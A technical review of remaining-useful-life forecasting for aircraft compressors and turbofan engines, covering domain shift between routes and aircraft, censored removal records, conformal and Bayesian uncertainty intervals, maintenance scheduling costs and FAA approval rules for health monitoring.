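Here $r$ is the average ratio of final to initial surge margin among the training units. If $r$ is 0.6 and a unit's margin starts at 20 percent and falls by 0.8 percentage points per 1,000 hours, the line reaches the removal level of 12 percent after 10,000 hours. The periods are then $T_1 = 10{,}000$ and $T_2 = 2{,}500$ hours. Each training unit gets its own periods in the same way.

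The estimate is sensitive to the early slope. If the fall were 0.6 points per 1,000 hours instead of 0.8, the estimated lifetime would be about 13,300 hours. The paper doesn't state how long the early phase lasts, and an airline can't make the estimate until that phase is over.

### From two compressors to three others

In the first experiment, the training set consisted of two compressors from the left side of one aircraft, with lifetimes of about 6,900 and 6,300 flight hours. The three test units came from another position, another aircraft or both.

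The experiment compared three kinds of model. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new case and the training examples, and gives an uncertainty range. In a Wiener process, the margin falls at the average rate of the training units, with random fluctuations. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the error in flight hours.

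| Test compressor | Lifetime | Boosting, fixed age scale | Boosting, adapted scale | Gaussian process, adapted scale | Wiener process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 | 2,413 |
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 | 1,477 |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 | 2,690 |

In the hardest transfer, the error fell by 61 percent, from 1,952 to 761 hours. About two-thirds of that reduction came from adapting the age scale and the rest from switching to a Gaussian process. The experiment didn't test a Gaussian process with a fixed age scale.

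On the same unit, boosting with only the fixed age waves had an error of 1,150 hours, almost the same as the 1,149 hours for boosting with wear features and an adapted scale, though the latter made fewer large errors. The fixed scale did this much harm here only when combined with the wear features.

The easy transfer is weak evidence that the sensors help predict remaining life. The test unit lasted about 6,600 hours, which happens to be the average of the two training lifetimes. Subtracting the unit's age from that average would have given an error of almost zero, compared with 128 hours for the best models.

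According to the text, the Gaussian process beat adapted boosting in both difficult transfers, but the table shows that its error was slightly higher for the unit on the same aircraft, 1,237 hours against 1,222. The Wiener process is easy to beat, because always guessing that half of a unit's life remains would give similar average errors, of about 2,400, 1,650 and 2,800 hours.

The unit that lasted 9,665 hours flew on the same aircraft as the training units but lasted at least 40 percent longer. Five compressors are too few to establish the cause, but an airline should not assume that routes explain every difference in lifetime. The paper doesn't report the routes of individual aircraft, so it tests transfers between aircraft and positions, but not specifically between short and long flights.

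### Leaving out one compressor at a time

In a larger test, Zhang, Prakash and Tang trained on 17 of the 18 units and predicted the one left out, repeating this for every unit. The mean absolute error averaged 1,276 hours for boosting with a fixed age scale, 426 for boosting with an adapted scale and 412 for the Gaussian process with an adapted scale. Nearly all of the improvement here came from adapting the scale.

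The results for individual units differ somewhat from the paper's description of them. It identifies three units with poor results and puts the Gaussian process below 600 hours on the other 15. In the table, four units exceed 600 hours:

| Unit | Boosting, fixed age scale | Gaussian process, adapted scale |
|---|---|---|
| 02 | 734 | 877 |
| 07 | 2,955 | 962 |
| 09 | 716 | 1,129 |
| 11 | 2,141 | 1,283 |

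The paper leaves out unit 07 and counts 15 units on which the Gaussian process did better than the fixed-scale model. Across all 18 units, the Gaussian process did better on 16 and worse only on units 02 and 09. So the adapted scale usually helps, but an airline can't count on it to help for any particular compressor.

Zhang, Prakash and Tang found that, early in life, the surge margins of units 02, 09 and 11 moved less steadily in one direction than those of the other units. They propose using this as a warning sign, calculated from the first 20 percent of a unit's observations. The idea is sensible, but they found the pattern after seeing which units had large errors, so it needs a test on new compressors. Also, nobody knows when a unit still in service has passed 20 percent of its life.

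This test is also easier than the first in an important respect. The 17 training units cover a much wider range of lifetimes, and they may include other compressors from the test unit's aircraft.

### Errors in hours require the true lifetime

The models predict the fraction of a unit's life that is left. Zhang, Prakash and Tang convert the errors to hours by multiplying them by the unit's true lifetime, which an airline wouldn't know in advance. They use the true lifetime only for scoring, but this makes the errors look smaller than they could be in practice.

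For the unit that lasted 9,665 hours, the early estimate was about 11,700 hours, which is 21 percent too high. An airline would have to use that estimate to convert the predicted fraction of life remaining into hours. Even if the model predicted the fraction perfectly, the forecast would be about 2,000 hours too late when the unit was new and about 1,000 hours too late on average over its life.

The study also lacks an obvious comparison, which is to use the lifetime estimate without any learned model. The predicted fraction left would then be

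$$1 - \frac{t}{\hat{T}}.$$

Using the lifetime estimate for this unit, and the true lifetime for the conversion as in the paper, would give an average error of about 840 hours if the forecasts are spread evenly over the unit's life. Both learned models with the adapted scale had errors of more than 1,200 hours. For the hardest transfer, the paper calls the lifetime estimate accurate but gives no figure. If that estimate were 10 percent too high, this simple method would have an error of about 510 hours, compared with 761 for the Gaussian process. Much of the useful information may therefore be in the early trend, and the learned model may add little.

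All 18 of the paper's "run-to-failure" records end at planned removals, so the removal level $r$ partly reflects when maintenance planners chose to act. Compressor failures that came without warning appear to be missing, although these are the ones an airline would most like to predict.

Independent researchers would have difficulty checking the results because Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, owns the data and must approve any access. The company also funded the research and employs one of the three authors.

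Conference slides from PHM Society's *Panel 6* (2023) give a rough idea of how well monitoring tools predict real failures. A model for cabin air compressors on the Boeing 787 predicted 7 of 13 failures in a test set, 30 to 60 days ahead. (Zhang, Prakash and Tang don't disclose their aircraft type, so their compressors may differ in design.) For the 787's air cycle machine, another part of the air conditioning, about three-quarters of alerts were correct, and they caught 55 percent of failures. These systems only have to warn of an approaching failure, which is easier than predicting remaining life thousands of hours ahead.

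### Dust and heat on whole engines

Published studies of sensor data from airline engines often address problems other than predicting remaining useful life. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Exhaust Gas Temperature of Turbofan Engines* (2022) models exhaust temperature using readings taken every second throughout real flights. *A Framework for an ML-Based Predictive Turbofan Engine Health Model* (2025) uses data from engines in service to detect early loss of performance.

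Maintenance companies have more direct evidence of how an engine's operating location affects wear. In *Evaluation of Total Engine Performance Degradation Based on Modular Efficiencies*, Ebmeyer, Friedrichs and colleagues (2011) summarise data on more than 60 engines of one type. Exhaust temperature rose clearly faster in engines that had more than 30 percent of their airport operations in sandy or dusty areas. They estimate that such conditions may double the wear rate, although individual engines varied widely.

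Ebmeyer and colleagues also followed one CF6-80C2 that operated permanently from the Middle East. It used up its exhaust temperature margin of about 60 °C in roughly 800 flights, whereas engines of this type usually stay on the wing for 3,000 to 3,500 flights. They call it an extreme case. The measurements are reliable, though, since the temperature rise in flight data (5.5 percent) closely matched the rise measured in a test cell after the engine was removed (5.3 percent).

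Sand had eroded the compressor blades and blocked the cooling holes of the turbine blades. The compressor caused most of the early loss, but from about flight 400 the overheated turbine contributed more and more. Exhaust temperature rose slowly between flights 250 and 350 and then by about 1.25 percent per 100 flights. A straight line fitted to the slow early rise, like the line in the compressor study, would have predicted a much longer life.

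The other engines on the same aircraft also wore quickly, but the outer engines wore faster than the inner ones. Ebmeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the outer engines taking in more dust during taxiing, take-off and braking with reverse thrust. As with the air compressors, units on the same aircraft can age at different rates despite flying the same routes.

Evidence on flight length is less clear. In *Analysis of V2500 Engine Deterioration by Operator*, Barbu, Bertoni and colleagues (2018) used records from the maintenance company MTU to study about 960 shop visits by engines of 26 airlines. They measured the share of turbine parts that inspectors rejected, which was higher on average for a Middle Eastern airline than for a North American one.

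Barbu and colleagues conclude that the number of flights matters more than the number of hours, because only flights had a statistically significant effect in both of the last two stages of the low-pressure turbine. For the high-pressure turbine, however, their airline-level models selected hours more often. In some of their models of individual engines, longer flights were associated with fewer rejected blades but more rejected vanes, the fixed parts that direct the gas. These results fit the idea that flight length affects each part differently, but they don't provide a reliable conversion rate.

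Barbu and colleagues couldn't link an engine to the routes it had flown, because airlines move engines between aircraft and the flight data came from 2017, while the shop visits dated from 2011 to 2016. They therefore assigned each engine the average climate of its airline's network. Zhan and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since data from engines in service rarely cover the dust and pollution each engine encountered.

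### Newer engines in dusty places

Aviation authorities have responded to dust damage in the LEAP-1A. The FAA (2025), the US aviation authority, describes two in-flight shutdowns of these engines, which had flown extensively in the Middle East and North Africa. The manufacturer found cracks in the first-stage blades of the high-pressure turbine. According to FlightGlobal, dust buildup had made the blades deteriorate faster. Inspections in that region began in 2022, and in 2025 the manufacturer called for similar ones in South Asia.

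The European directive *EASA AD 2025-0171R2* (2025) defines "critical departures" as take-offs in India, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Bhutan, Bangladesh and the Maldives. It also divides the engines into two groups by model. The consultancy mba (2025) gives the interval between repeat inspections as 150 flights for high-thrust engines and 300 for low-thrust ones. Airlines have to work out how many take-offs each engine has made in these countries, not just its total number of flights.

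These reports show that the damage occurs in service, but they don't measure how much faster the engines wear. Measuring that would require the number of cracked and healthy blades in each region after the same number of flights.

FlightGlobal reported that a GE Aerospace vice-president acknowledged "a shortfall in time-on-wing, particularly in the Middle East and India" for the LEAP engine. Time on wing is how long an engine stays installed between removals. The statement is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company's own product, but it includes no figure.

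Claims about improvements deserve more caution. GE Aerospace says that upgraded parts have more than doubled the time on wing of its GEnx engine in harsh environments. It cites one engine in the Middle East that passed 4,000 flights, but a single engine's result can't establish an average. Pratt & Whitney's target for an upgrade called Hot Section Plus is to nearly double the time on wing of the PW1100G-JM, according to Aircraft Monitor.

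If an upgrade doubles time on wing, a model trained on records from engines with the old parts will predict removal far too early for upgraded engines. This domain shift would occur even if the airline kept flying the same routes.

### A competition with simulated engines

The results of the PHM Society's 2025 competition don't show how well the methods work on real engines, because the data came from a simulation called AGTF30 (Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues, *Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines*, 2025). Participants had to predict how many flights remain before a "commercial jet engine" needs a compressor wash, a compressor shop visit or a turbine shop visit (PHM Society, *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge*, 2025).

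The PHM 2025 Data Challenge showed, as the 2008 competition did, that a model can score well on one set of engines and poorly on new ones. Participants again got daily scores on one set, this time four test engines, but only one scored attempt at the four engines that decided the competition. The table uses scores from the PHM Society's *PHM 2025 Data Challenge Ongoing Leader Board* (2025), where 0 is perfect.

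| Team | Test score (rank) | Final score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 0.35 (1) | 97.7 (12) |
| WISDOM | 1.8 (2) | 96.5 (11) |
| ICDI | 13.6 (3) | 104.1 (13) |
| PHHQ | 21.2 (4) | 128.7 (16) |
| aeae | 23.2 (5) | 89.0 (10) |
| SAM-IPA-1 | 37.1 (7) | 47.5 (1) |

Pankaj and colleagues, the MathWorks team, found that two of the four test engines flew over a wider range of altitudes and speeds than the training engines and needed maintenance more often. Two of the four engines in the final also flew over the wider range. Both tests therefore included a change in flight conditions, which can't by itself explain why the leading teams did so much worse in the final.

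Han and Liang's team, PHHQ, fell from fourth place to sixteenth. In *Estimating Cycles to Maintenance Events For Jet Engines Using Engine-specific Measurement Residual* (2025), they suspect that the two sets differed in other ways, and point out that with only 47 samples, one very bad prediction could strongly affect a score. Tuning to the daily scores is another likely cause.

The MathWorks team (Pankaj and colleagues) also used data that an airline wouldn't have yet. The organisers had split each engine's history into short files and shuffled them. The team put the files back in order and used the reconstructed history, including files recorded after the point of each prediction, to check and adjust its predictions.

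All the training records stopped at 20,000 flights, and the labels counted down to that point as if maintenance had taken place then. Pankaj and colleagues recognised these final events as artificial and excluded them from training. Labels for real engines can contain the same error if a researcher treats every engine removal as the end of the engine's life.

### How early removal hides an engine's full life

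Let $T$ be the flight on which an engine would reach its wear limit and $C$ the flight after which the airline removes it for another reason. The airline observes only the earlier of the two, and the record is censored if that is $C$.

In an invented fleet, five engines would reach their wear limits after 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 flights, an average of 8,000. The airline has to remove every engine by flight 9,000, when a disk reaches its permitted life, so it never sees the last two reach their wear limits. If a researcher counts those two removals as the end of life, the average falls to 7,200 flights. Dropping the two records increases the error, giving an average of 6,000 flights, because it discards the longest-lasting engines.

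Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data, keeps both kinds of record. It looks for the distribution of lifetimes that makes this product as large as possible:

$$L = \prod_{\text{complete}} p(t_i) \times \prod_{\text{censored}} P(T > t_i).$$

A complete record contributes the probability density $p$ of reaching the limit at flight $t_i$, and a censored record contributes the probability of lasting beyond $t_i$. This uses all the records, but in the invented fleet any estimate of life beyond 9,000 flights still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because the airline has no observations past that point.

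The formula also assumes that engines are removed for reasons unrelated to their remaining life. Removals at a disk's life limit may roughly meet this assumption, but removals based on engine condition do not. Suppose that before each summer an airline removes the engines that look most worn. An engine removed at flight 5,000 probably had fewer flights left than the engines that stayed in service. The formula treats it as typical of those engines, so its forecasts will tend to be too late.

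Monitoring can cause the same problem. Operators gave feedback on 33 of the alerts for the 787's air cycle machine, and the slides list 31 removals. Nobody can observe how long those units would have lasted if they had stayed on the aircraft.

Censoring can also differ between sub-fleets. If airlines in dusty regions inspect engines often and remove them for cracked blades before the exhaust temperature margin runs out, most complete margin records will come from milder climates. A model trained only on complete records would learn least about the engines that wear fastest. Survival analysis could use the incomplete records, but only if the airline recorded why each engine was removed. In the MTU records, Barbu and colleagues found that the reasons for removal weren't standardised. Some airlines also scrapped every part regardless of condition.

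The 18 compressor records may have a related bias, because Zhang, Prakash and Tang selected only units that had already come off the aircraft. If the longest-lasting compressors in the fleet were still flying, the study left them out, and its typical lifetimes are too short.

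## Tests of uncertainty estimates under changed conditions

A maintenance planner needs a range as well as a single forecast, because an engine forecast to have 250 flights left could have only 150. The range is usually a 95 percent interval, which should contain the true remaining useful life in 95 percent of cases.

Suppose a workshop needs 150 flights' notice, and the airline books a shop visit as soon as the lower end of the interval falls to 150. If the interval is the forecast plus or minus 100 flights, the airline books at a forecast of 250 and removes the engine 150 flights later, with about 100 flights of life unused. If the interval is plus or minus 200 flights, it books at a forecast of 350 and leaves about 200 flights unused. A wider interval therefore wastes more engine life, even when the forecast is right. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable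 Conditions*, by Zhang, Prakash and Tang, recommends a similar rule, which triggers removal when the lower end of the interval crosses a safety threshold.

The rule fails if the true RUL is below the interval's lower bound. After the invented engine moved to long routes, the model with corrected readings predicted twice the true RUL. With the same error here, an engine with a forecast of 250 flights and a lower bound of 150 would have 125 left, so it would reach the end of its life 25 flights before its workshop slot.

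Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } l_i \le y_i \le u_i}{N},$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of the interval for case $i$. A 95 percent interval is well calibrated if its coverage is close to 95 percent. Width matters too, since an interval from 0 to 20,000 flights would cover every engine and help nobody. Coverage also counts misses on both sides alike, but the booking rule fails only when the true RUL is below the interval. That should happen in 2.5 percent of cases if misses are evenly split, and in 5 percent if they all fall on that side.

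### How models produce a range

The simplest method gives a network two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and trains it to minimise

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a separate penalty. The network therefore learns to predict a large $\sigma$ for the kinds of readings on which it made large errors in training. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$.

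This $\sigma$ describes noise in the data, but the network itself may also be wrong. A deep ensemble tries to account for that by training several networks from different random starting weights and adding their disagreement to the noise:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \text{mean}(\sigma_m^2) + \text{variance}(\mu_m).$$

If five networks predict 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 flights, each with a $\sigma$ of 10, the total variance is $100 + 50 = 150$. The 100 is each network's own variance, and the 50 is the variance between their predictions. Including the second term widens the interval from about ±20 flights to ±24.

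A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight and makes many predictions, each with weights drawn at random from these distributions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random parts of a single network for each prediction. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), most deep learning methods that estimate uncertainty in prognostics use dropout.

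The intervals of a Gaussian process widen as a new case becomes less similar to the training examples. Exact calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the large N-CMAPSS dataset, *Uncertainty-aware Remaining Useful Life predictors* (Biggio, Wieland and colleagues, 2021) therefore used approximations that summarise the data with a much smaller set of points.

Comparing the predictions of several networks reveals an unfamiliar situation only if those predictions differ. Every network trained on the invented engine's short flights could learn the same formula. For a long-route engine with 25 flights left, they would then all predict zero from the uncorrected reading.

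### Conformal prediction and exchangeable engines

Conformal prediction makes an interval out of any forecast by using the model's errors on engines held back from training, called calibration engines. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, applied it to simulated jet engines. In its basic form, with one prediction per engine, it has three steps:

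1. Train the model on some of the engines.
2. Calculate the absolute error $|y_j - \hat{y}_j|$ on each of $n$ calibration engines and sort the errors by size.
3. Take the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$. The interval for a new engine is $\hat{y} \pm q$.

With 19 calibration engines and a desired coverage of 90 percent, $q$ is the 18th smallest error. If $q$ is 22 flights, a forecast of 100 flights becomes an interval from 78 to 122.

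The guarantee requires the new engine to be exchangeable with the calibration engines, meaning that reordering all 20 would not change their joint probability distribution. The new engine's error is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks by size, so the probability that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90 percent. This holds for any network and any error distribution, though a poor network gives wide intervals.

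A long-route engine is not exchangeable with short-route ones. If the model overestimates RUL on long routes, the new engine's error will tend to be larger than most of the calibration errors, and the 90 percent coverage guarantee no longer holds. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction (2025)* describes calibrating each group separately as a remedy when data are exchangeable within groups but not across them. But a 95 percent interval needs at least 19 calibration engines, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors. The airline would have to wait for 19 long-route engines to reach the end of their lives.

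Calibrating on readings from engines that the model has already trained on also breaks exchangeability, even when the route stays the same. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured the effect on C-MAPSS in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. When they held back whole engines for calibration, constant-width 95 percent intervals covered 96 percent of readings from new engines. When they instead drew calibration readings at random from all the training engines, coverage fell to 90 percent overall, and from 90 to 78 percent in the worst of five RUL ranges. The faulty intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so they would have looked better to a planner.

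The correctly calibrated intervals were still imprecise. Those calibrated on whole engines averaged about 80 flights wide, when the highest RUL label was only 125. Lawal and colleagues used fairly simple models and at most 3,000 training readings, so a better model should give narrower intervals.

### What reweighting can repair

If the two fleets differ only in how often each kind of reading occurs, the airline can reweight the calibration errors. Each error gets the weight

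$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)},$$

the probability density of its reading in the target divided by that in the source. Calibration cases that resemble the long-route fleet then count for more. In practice, a classifier trained to tell the fleets apart provides an estimate of the weights, which requires no RUL labels from the target.

Lawal and colleagues tested ordinary and reweighted conformal intervals on six engineering datasets other than C-MAPSS. The target data overlapped the source data but contained a different mix of conditions. Ordinary intervals covered 91 percent of cases on average and 83 percent in the worst subgroup. Reweighting raised these figures to 95 and 92 percent, counting only cases where the method gave an interval.

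It often gives none, because a few heavily weighted cases can carry almost the whole calculation. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

If 18 calibration engines have a weight of 0.1 and two have a weight of 5, the 20 engines provide only about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones. When the new case has too much weight compared with the calibration cases, the interval becomes infinite and is no use as a prediction. In the overlapping tests, the limit was the shortage of similar calibration cases. Knowing the exact weights didn't help, since the interval was infinite in 28 percent of cases with exact weights and 26 percent with estimated ones.

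Reweighting can't correct the intervals when the relation between readings and RUL changes. In the invented engine with corrected readings, both fleets produce the same range of readings, so every weight is 1 and the intervals stay at, say, ±10 flights. If long flights wear the engine twice as fast, the forecast is 50 flights too high at the start of the engine's life, and the error shrinks steadily to zero at the end. The true RUL is below the interval until the last fifth of the engine's life, when the error is at most 10 flights, so coverage is 20 percent.

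Some newer methods recalibrate without target labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own predictions on target data as provisional labels. On image classifiers, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. For the invented engine, the provisional labels would be twice the true RUL, so recalibrating with them would not reveal the error.

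Another method handles changes in the mix of known groups. In classification tests, the adaptive procedures in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) kept their coverage in every mix, while standard conformal prediction lost coverage in some. An airline could use this idea if its share of long flights changes, provided that its calibration engines include some that flew long routes.

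### Coverage measured on engines and compressors

Published coverage figures come from quite different tests. The table lists results for 95 percent intervals.

| Study | Difference between training and test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* | None intended (C-MAPSS) | 93.5 to 95.2% |
| Lawal and colleagues | New fault, same flight condition (C-MAPSS) | 53 to 99%, depending on the method |
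| Lawal and colleagues | Higher ship speeds (simulated naval gas turbine) | 80% and 54% for two Gaussian process methods |
| *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* | Other aircraft or mounting positions | 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% |

None of these experiments trained a model on short flights and measured coverage on long ones.

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier also used C-MAPSS without a deliberate shift, aiming for coverage between 75 and 90 percent. Their weighted method had the best average coverage. It gives more weight to calibration readings taken at a similar flight number, reducing the weight by 1 percent for each flight of difference. The weights don't depend on flight conditions, so they wouldn't correct for a new route.

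In the new-fault test, methods were trained on FD001 and tested on FD003, which adds fan faults. Some methods kept high coverage. Constant-width conformal intervals, for example, contained 94 percent of the true RUL values, although this wasn't guaranteed because the relation between readings and RUL had changed. Much of this success is probably because point errors grew only 1.4-fold. Across all the datasets of Lawal and colleagues, methods whose errors grew more also tended to lose more coverage.

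The naval test is closer to a change of flight profile, although its models estimate a turbine's current compressor wear, not its remaining life. The models were trained at speeds up to 21 knots and tested at 24 to 27 knots. With default settings, a Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value in every case, but they were twice as wide as the full range of possible values. Tuning on the low-speed data narrowed them to 1.4 times that range and cut coverage to 80 percent. Coverage for a conformal version fell from 100 to 54 percent. The low-speed data could not be used to choose settings that would work at high speeds, and an airline tuning a model on short flights would have the same difficulty.

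*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* compares six methods on N-CMAPSS. Basora, Viens and colleagues trained on 33 engines and tested on 21, with all three flight classes in both groups. Across the methods, the RMSE ranged only from 8.2 to 8.6 flights, but the average predicted standard deviation ranged from 8.6 to 11.3.

The Bayesian networks and the two-output network were well calibrated on short-haul engines but far too confident on long-haul ones, even though long flights made up 62 percent of the training windows and short flights only 10 percent. Ensembles and dropout gave intervals that were too wide on short-haul engines and did better on long-haul ones. Plenty of training data from a flight class therefore didn't ensure reliable intervals for it. The engines and faults also differ between classes, so flight length may not be the cause.

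The way Basora and colleagues chose their settings may have encouraged overconfidence. They split the windows at random, so the validation data came from engines the networks had trained on. The Bayesian networks' calibration also worsened sharply near the end of an engine's life, when an airline most needs to rely on the lower bound on remaining life.

### Why three well-covered compressors are weak evidence

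The compressor results look excellent and come from real aircraft, but each coverage figure is a share of the windows from a single unit. Neighbouring windows contain many of the same readings, and all the windows of a unit depend on the same early estimate of its lifetime. If that estimate is badly wrong, the prediction intervals will miss the true remaining life over long runs of windows.

With a hypothetical 500 independent cases, a measured coverage of 95 percent would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Here the number of independent cases is closer to three, the number of compressors. Even if a fourth compressor were exchangeable with these three, its coverage would have a one-in-four chance of being the lowest of the four, and three compressors are too few to estimate how low it might be.

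Zhang, Prakash and Tang report only prediction errors, not coverage, for the test that left out each of 18 compressors in turn. Coverage from that test would have given much stronger evidence, especially for the four units with errors above 600 hours, whose intervals should have been wide if they reflected the actual uncertainty.

Intervals with good coverage can also be too wide for planning. On the unit that lasted 9,665 hours, the Gaussian process had an RMSE of 1,723 hours. If its errors were normally distributed with constant spread, a calibrated 95 percent interval would be about 6,800 hours wide, or 70 percent of the unit's life. The actual intervals started wide and narrowed towards the end, which is more useful than a constant width.

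The model's intervals are for the fraction of life left, so converting them to hours adds the 21 percent error in this unit's early lifetime estimate. When the compressor was new, an interval of 90 to 100 percent would have been correct. Multiplying it by the estimated lifetime gives roughly 10,500 to 11,700 hours, which doesn't contain the true 9,665. The 93.2 percent coverage for this unit therefore doesn't apply to a forecast in hours.

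### Alarms for unfamiliar flights

An airline might accept prediction intervals that are unreliable on new routes if an alarm signaled when not to trust them. The simplest alarm checks whether each reading lies within the range seen in training. Others use a classifier that separates training data from new data, the effective sample size, or the model's uncertainty estimate.

In the invented engine example, the range check triggers too late for the uncorrected model. A long-route engine's readings first exceed the short-route maximum of 620 halfway through its life, when the model already predicts that it has no flights left. After correction, the readings stay within the training range, so the check never triggers, even though the forecasts are twice the true RUL.

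By contrast, a classifier that receives flight length classifies every long flight as new, so its alarm would be on all the time, even for an engine type whose wear doesn't depend on flight length. It detects changes in the inputs, whether or not they make the forecast wrong.

In the N-CMAPSS benchmark, three test engines had wear outside the range of the training engines, and their forecasts were inaccurate and badly calibrated. All six methods gave these forecasts slightly less uncertainty than those for engines with ordinary wear, so an alarm triggered by high uncertainty would have tended to miss them. One of the three, engine 11 of DS02, had flights similar to the training flights, so a check on flight conditions would probably have missed it too.

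The same methods did produce higher uncertainty estimates for DS04, the subset with fan faults, where their errors were largest. But the networks' training data included engines from DS04, which were already hard to predict during training. The estimates reflected difficulties present in training better than new ones.

Reweighted conformal prediction can serve as an alarm by abstaining. On five datasets where the target lay entirely outside the training range, it correctly abstained on 98 percent of cases. On C-MAPSS with the new fault, it abstained on only 37 percent, but its intervals covered 97 percent of the remaining cases, so the low abstention rate did little harm. In a test on concrete strength, it abstained on 97 percent of cases, but its intervals covered only two-thirds of the rest.

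Uncertainty estimates can fail even when almost all new inputs fall within the training range. Lawal and colleagues trained models on real measurements from a roadside air-quality sensor taken before December 2004, then applied them to the following months. On any one input, at most 1.6 percent of the new readings fell outside the training range. A Gaussian process's 95 percent intervals had contained at least 93 percent of the true values in earlier data held out from training, but their monthly coverage fell to between 69 and 74 percent from December to March. Winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relationship between its readings and the actual air quality.

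Zhang, Prakash and Tang propose treating an unsteady early trend in a compressor's surge margin as a warning sign. They would give such a compressor wider intervals and observe it for longer. This could catch a noisy lifetime estimate, but a compressor on a new route might show a steady early trend and still wear faster later.

Detecting a changed relation reliably takes some true lifetimes from the new route, but even a few can expose a large failure. If 95 percent intervals are correct, they have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing at least two of the first three long-route engines, so two misses would be a strong reason to stop using them. Three successes would be much weaker evidence that the intervals are correct, because intervals with only 60 percent coverage would still contain the true RUL of all three engines 22 percent of the time.

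### Scheduling removals with imperfect forecasts

How cautious a planner should be depends on costs. Suppose each flight of unused life costs one unit, and each flight by which the removal comes too late costs $k$ units. The expected cost is lowest when the airline plans the removal for the flight $n$ at which

$$P(\text{RUL} < n) = \frac{1}{1 + k}.$$

If removing an engine too late is 39 times as expensive as removing it too early, the airline should accept a 2.5 percent risk of failure before $n$, which makes $n$ the lower end of a symmetric 95 percent interval. If late removal is only 9 times as expensive, the airline should accept a 10 percent risk and fly the engine longer. A single predicted value isn't enough to make this choice because it doesn't include the probability of earlier failure.

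If a route change reduces the coverage of a 95 percent interval to 80 percent and the misses are evenly split, 10 percent of engines reach the end of their lives before the lower bound, four times the planned 2.5 percent. If all the misses fall below the lower bound, the share is 20 percent, eight times the planned level.

Zhang, Prakash and Tang cite two studies that schedule maintenance using uncertain forecasts. De Pater, Reijns and Mitici (2022) used imperfect RUL forecasts in alarm-based scheduling for aircraft engines, and Mitici, de Pater and colleagues (2023) used probabilistic forecasts to schedule maintenance for multiple components. A scheduler can allow only for the uncertainty included in the forecast, so if the predicted range becomes too narrow on a new route, the schedule will have too little margin. Zhang, Prakash and Tang also cite a 2025 review by Salinas-Camus, Goebel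 and Eleftheroglou, which treats uncertainty, robustness and real-world feasibility as open challenges for data-driven prognostics.

Some proposed maintenance rules rely heavily on a model's confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* suggests inspecting engines immediately when a critical forecast is very uncertain, and deferring maintenance when the model confidently predicts a short remaining life that still leaves a sufficient safety margin. This rule is reasonable for engines that fly like the training engines. On a new route, the model may give a narrow interval around a wrong forecast, as happened with the three out-of-range engines in the N-CMAPSS benchmark, and the rule would then defer maintenance on those engines. Until some engines have completed their lives on the new route, it would be safer to inspect engines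 flying it on the normal schedule, however narrow the interval is.

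## Approval rules and the evidence they ask for

An airline can't skip a required inspection just because a forecast is favorable. Aviation authorities approve each aircraft's required maintenance, and the evidence they want depends on how the airline uses the forecast. The forecast can provide advice in addition to the required maintenance, replace a required task, or support a change to the legal life limit of a critical part.

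### Advice, credit and life limits

An airline needs the least permission when it still does every required task and uses the forecast only as advice on ordering a spare engine, booking a workshop slot or removing an engine early. The main US guidance is the FAA's advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, with an editorial update in December 2025). It requires no authorisation for tasks that an airline sets itself and that don't influence airworthiness (whether the aircraft is fit to fly).

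Operators commonly do maintenance early. In the FAA's example, an operator removes a brake at 5 percent wear remaining, although the manufacturer's alert level is 2 percent, because waiting could make the repair more expensive. Removing an engine early because of an RUL forecast is a similar choice. The airline needs permission to use a forecast to skip a required task or do it later than the approved programme allows.

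Most monitoring in service has no effect on safety, and airlines adopted it for economic reasons, according to Rajamani (2025), in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*. (IVHM, integrated vehicle health management, is an industry term for such monitoring.)

Maintenance credit is an authority's permission to let monitoring replace or change a required task. The FAA uses the term when monitoring is the only source of information for judging airworthiness and for adjusting the interval or scope of maintenance. Rajamani gives the example of engine bearings, which shed metal into the oil as they wear. Mechanics might check magnetic plugs in the oil system for debris every 100 flight hours. If the manufacturer adds a sensor that measures debris continuously, it may be able to extend the interval to 500 hours, which would eliminate four of every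 five inspections.

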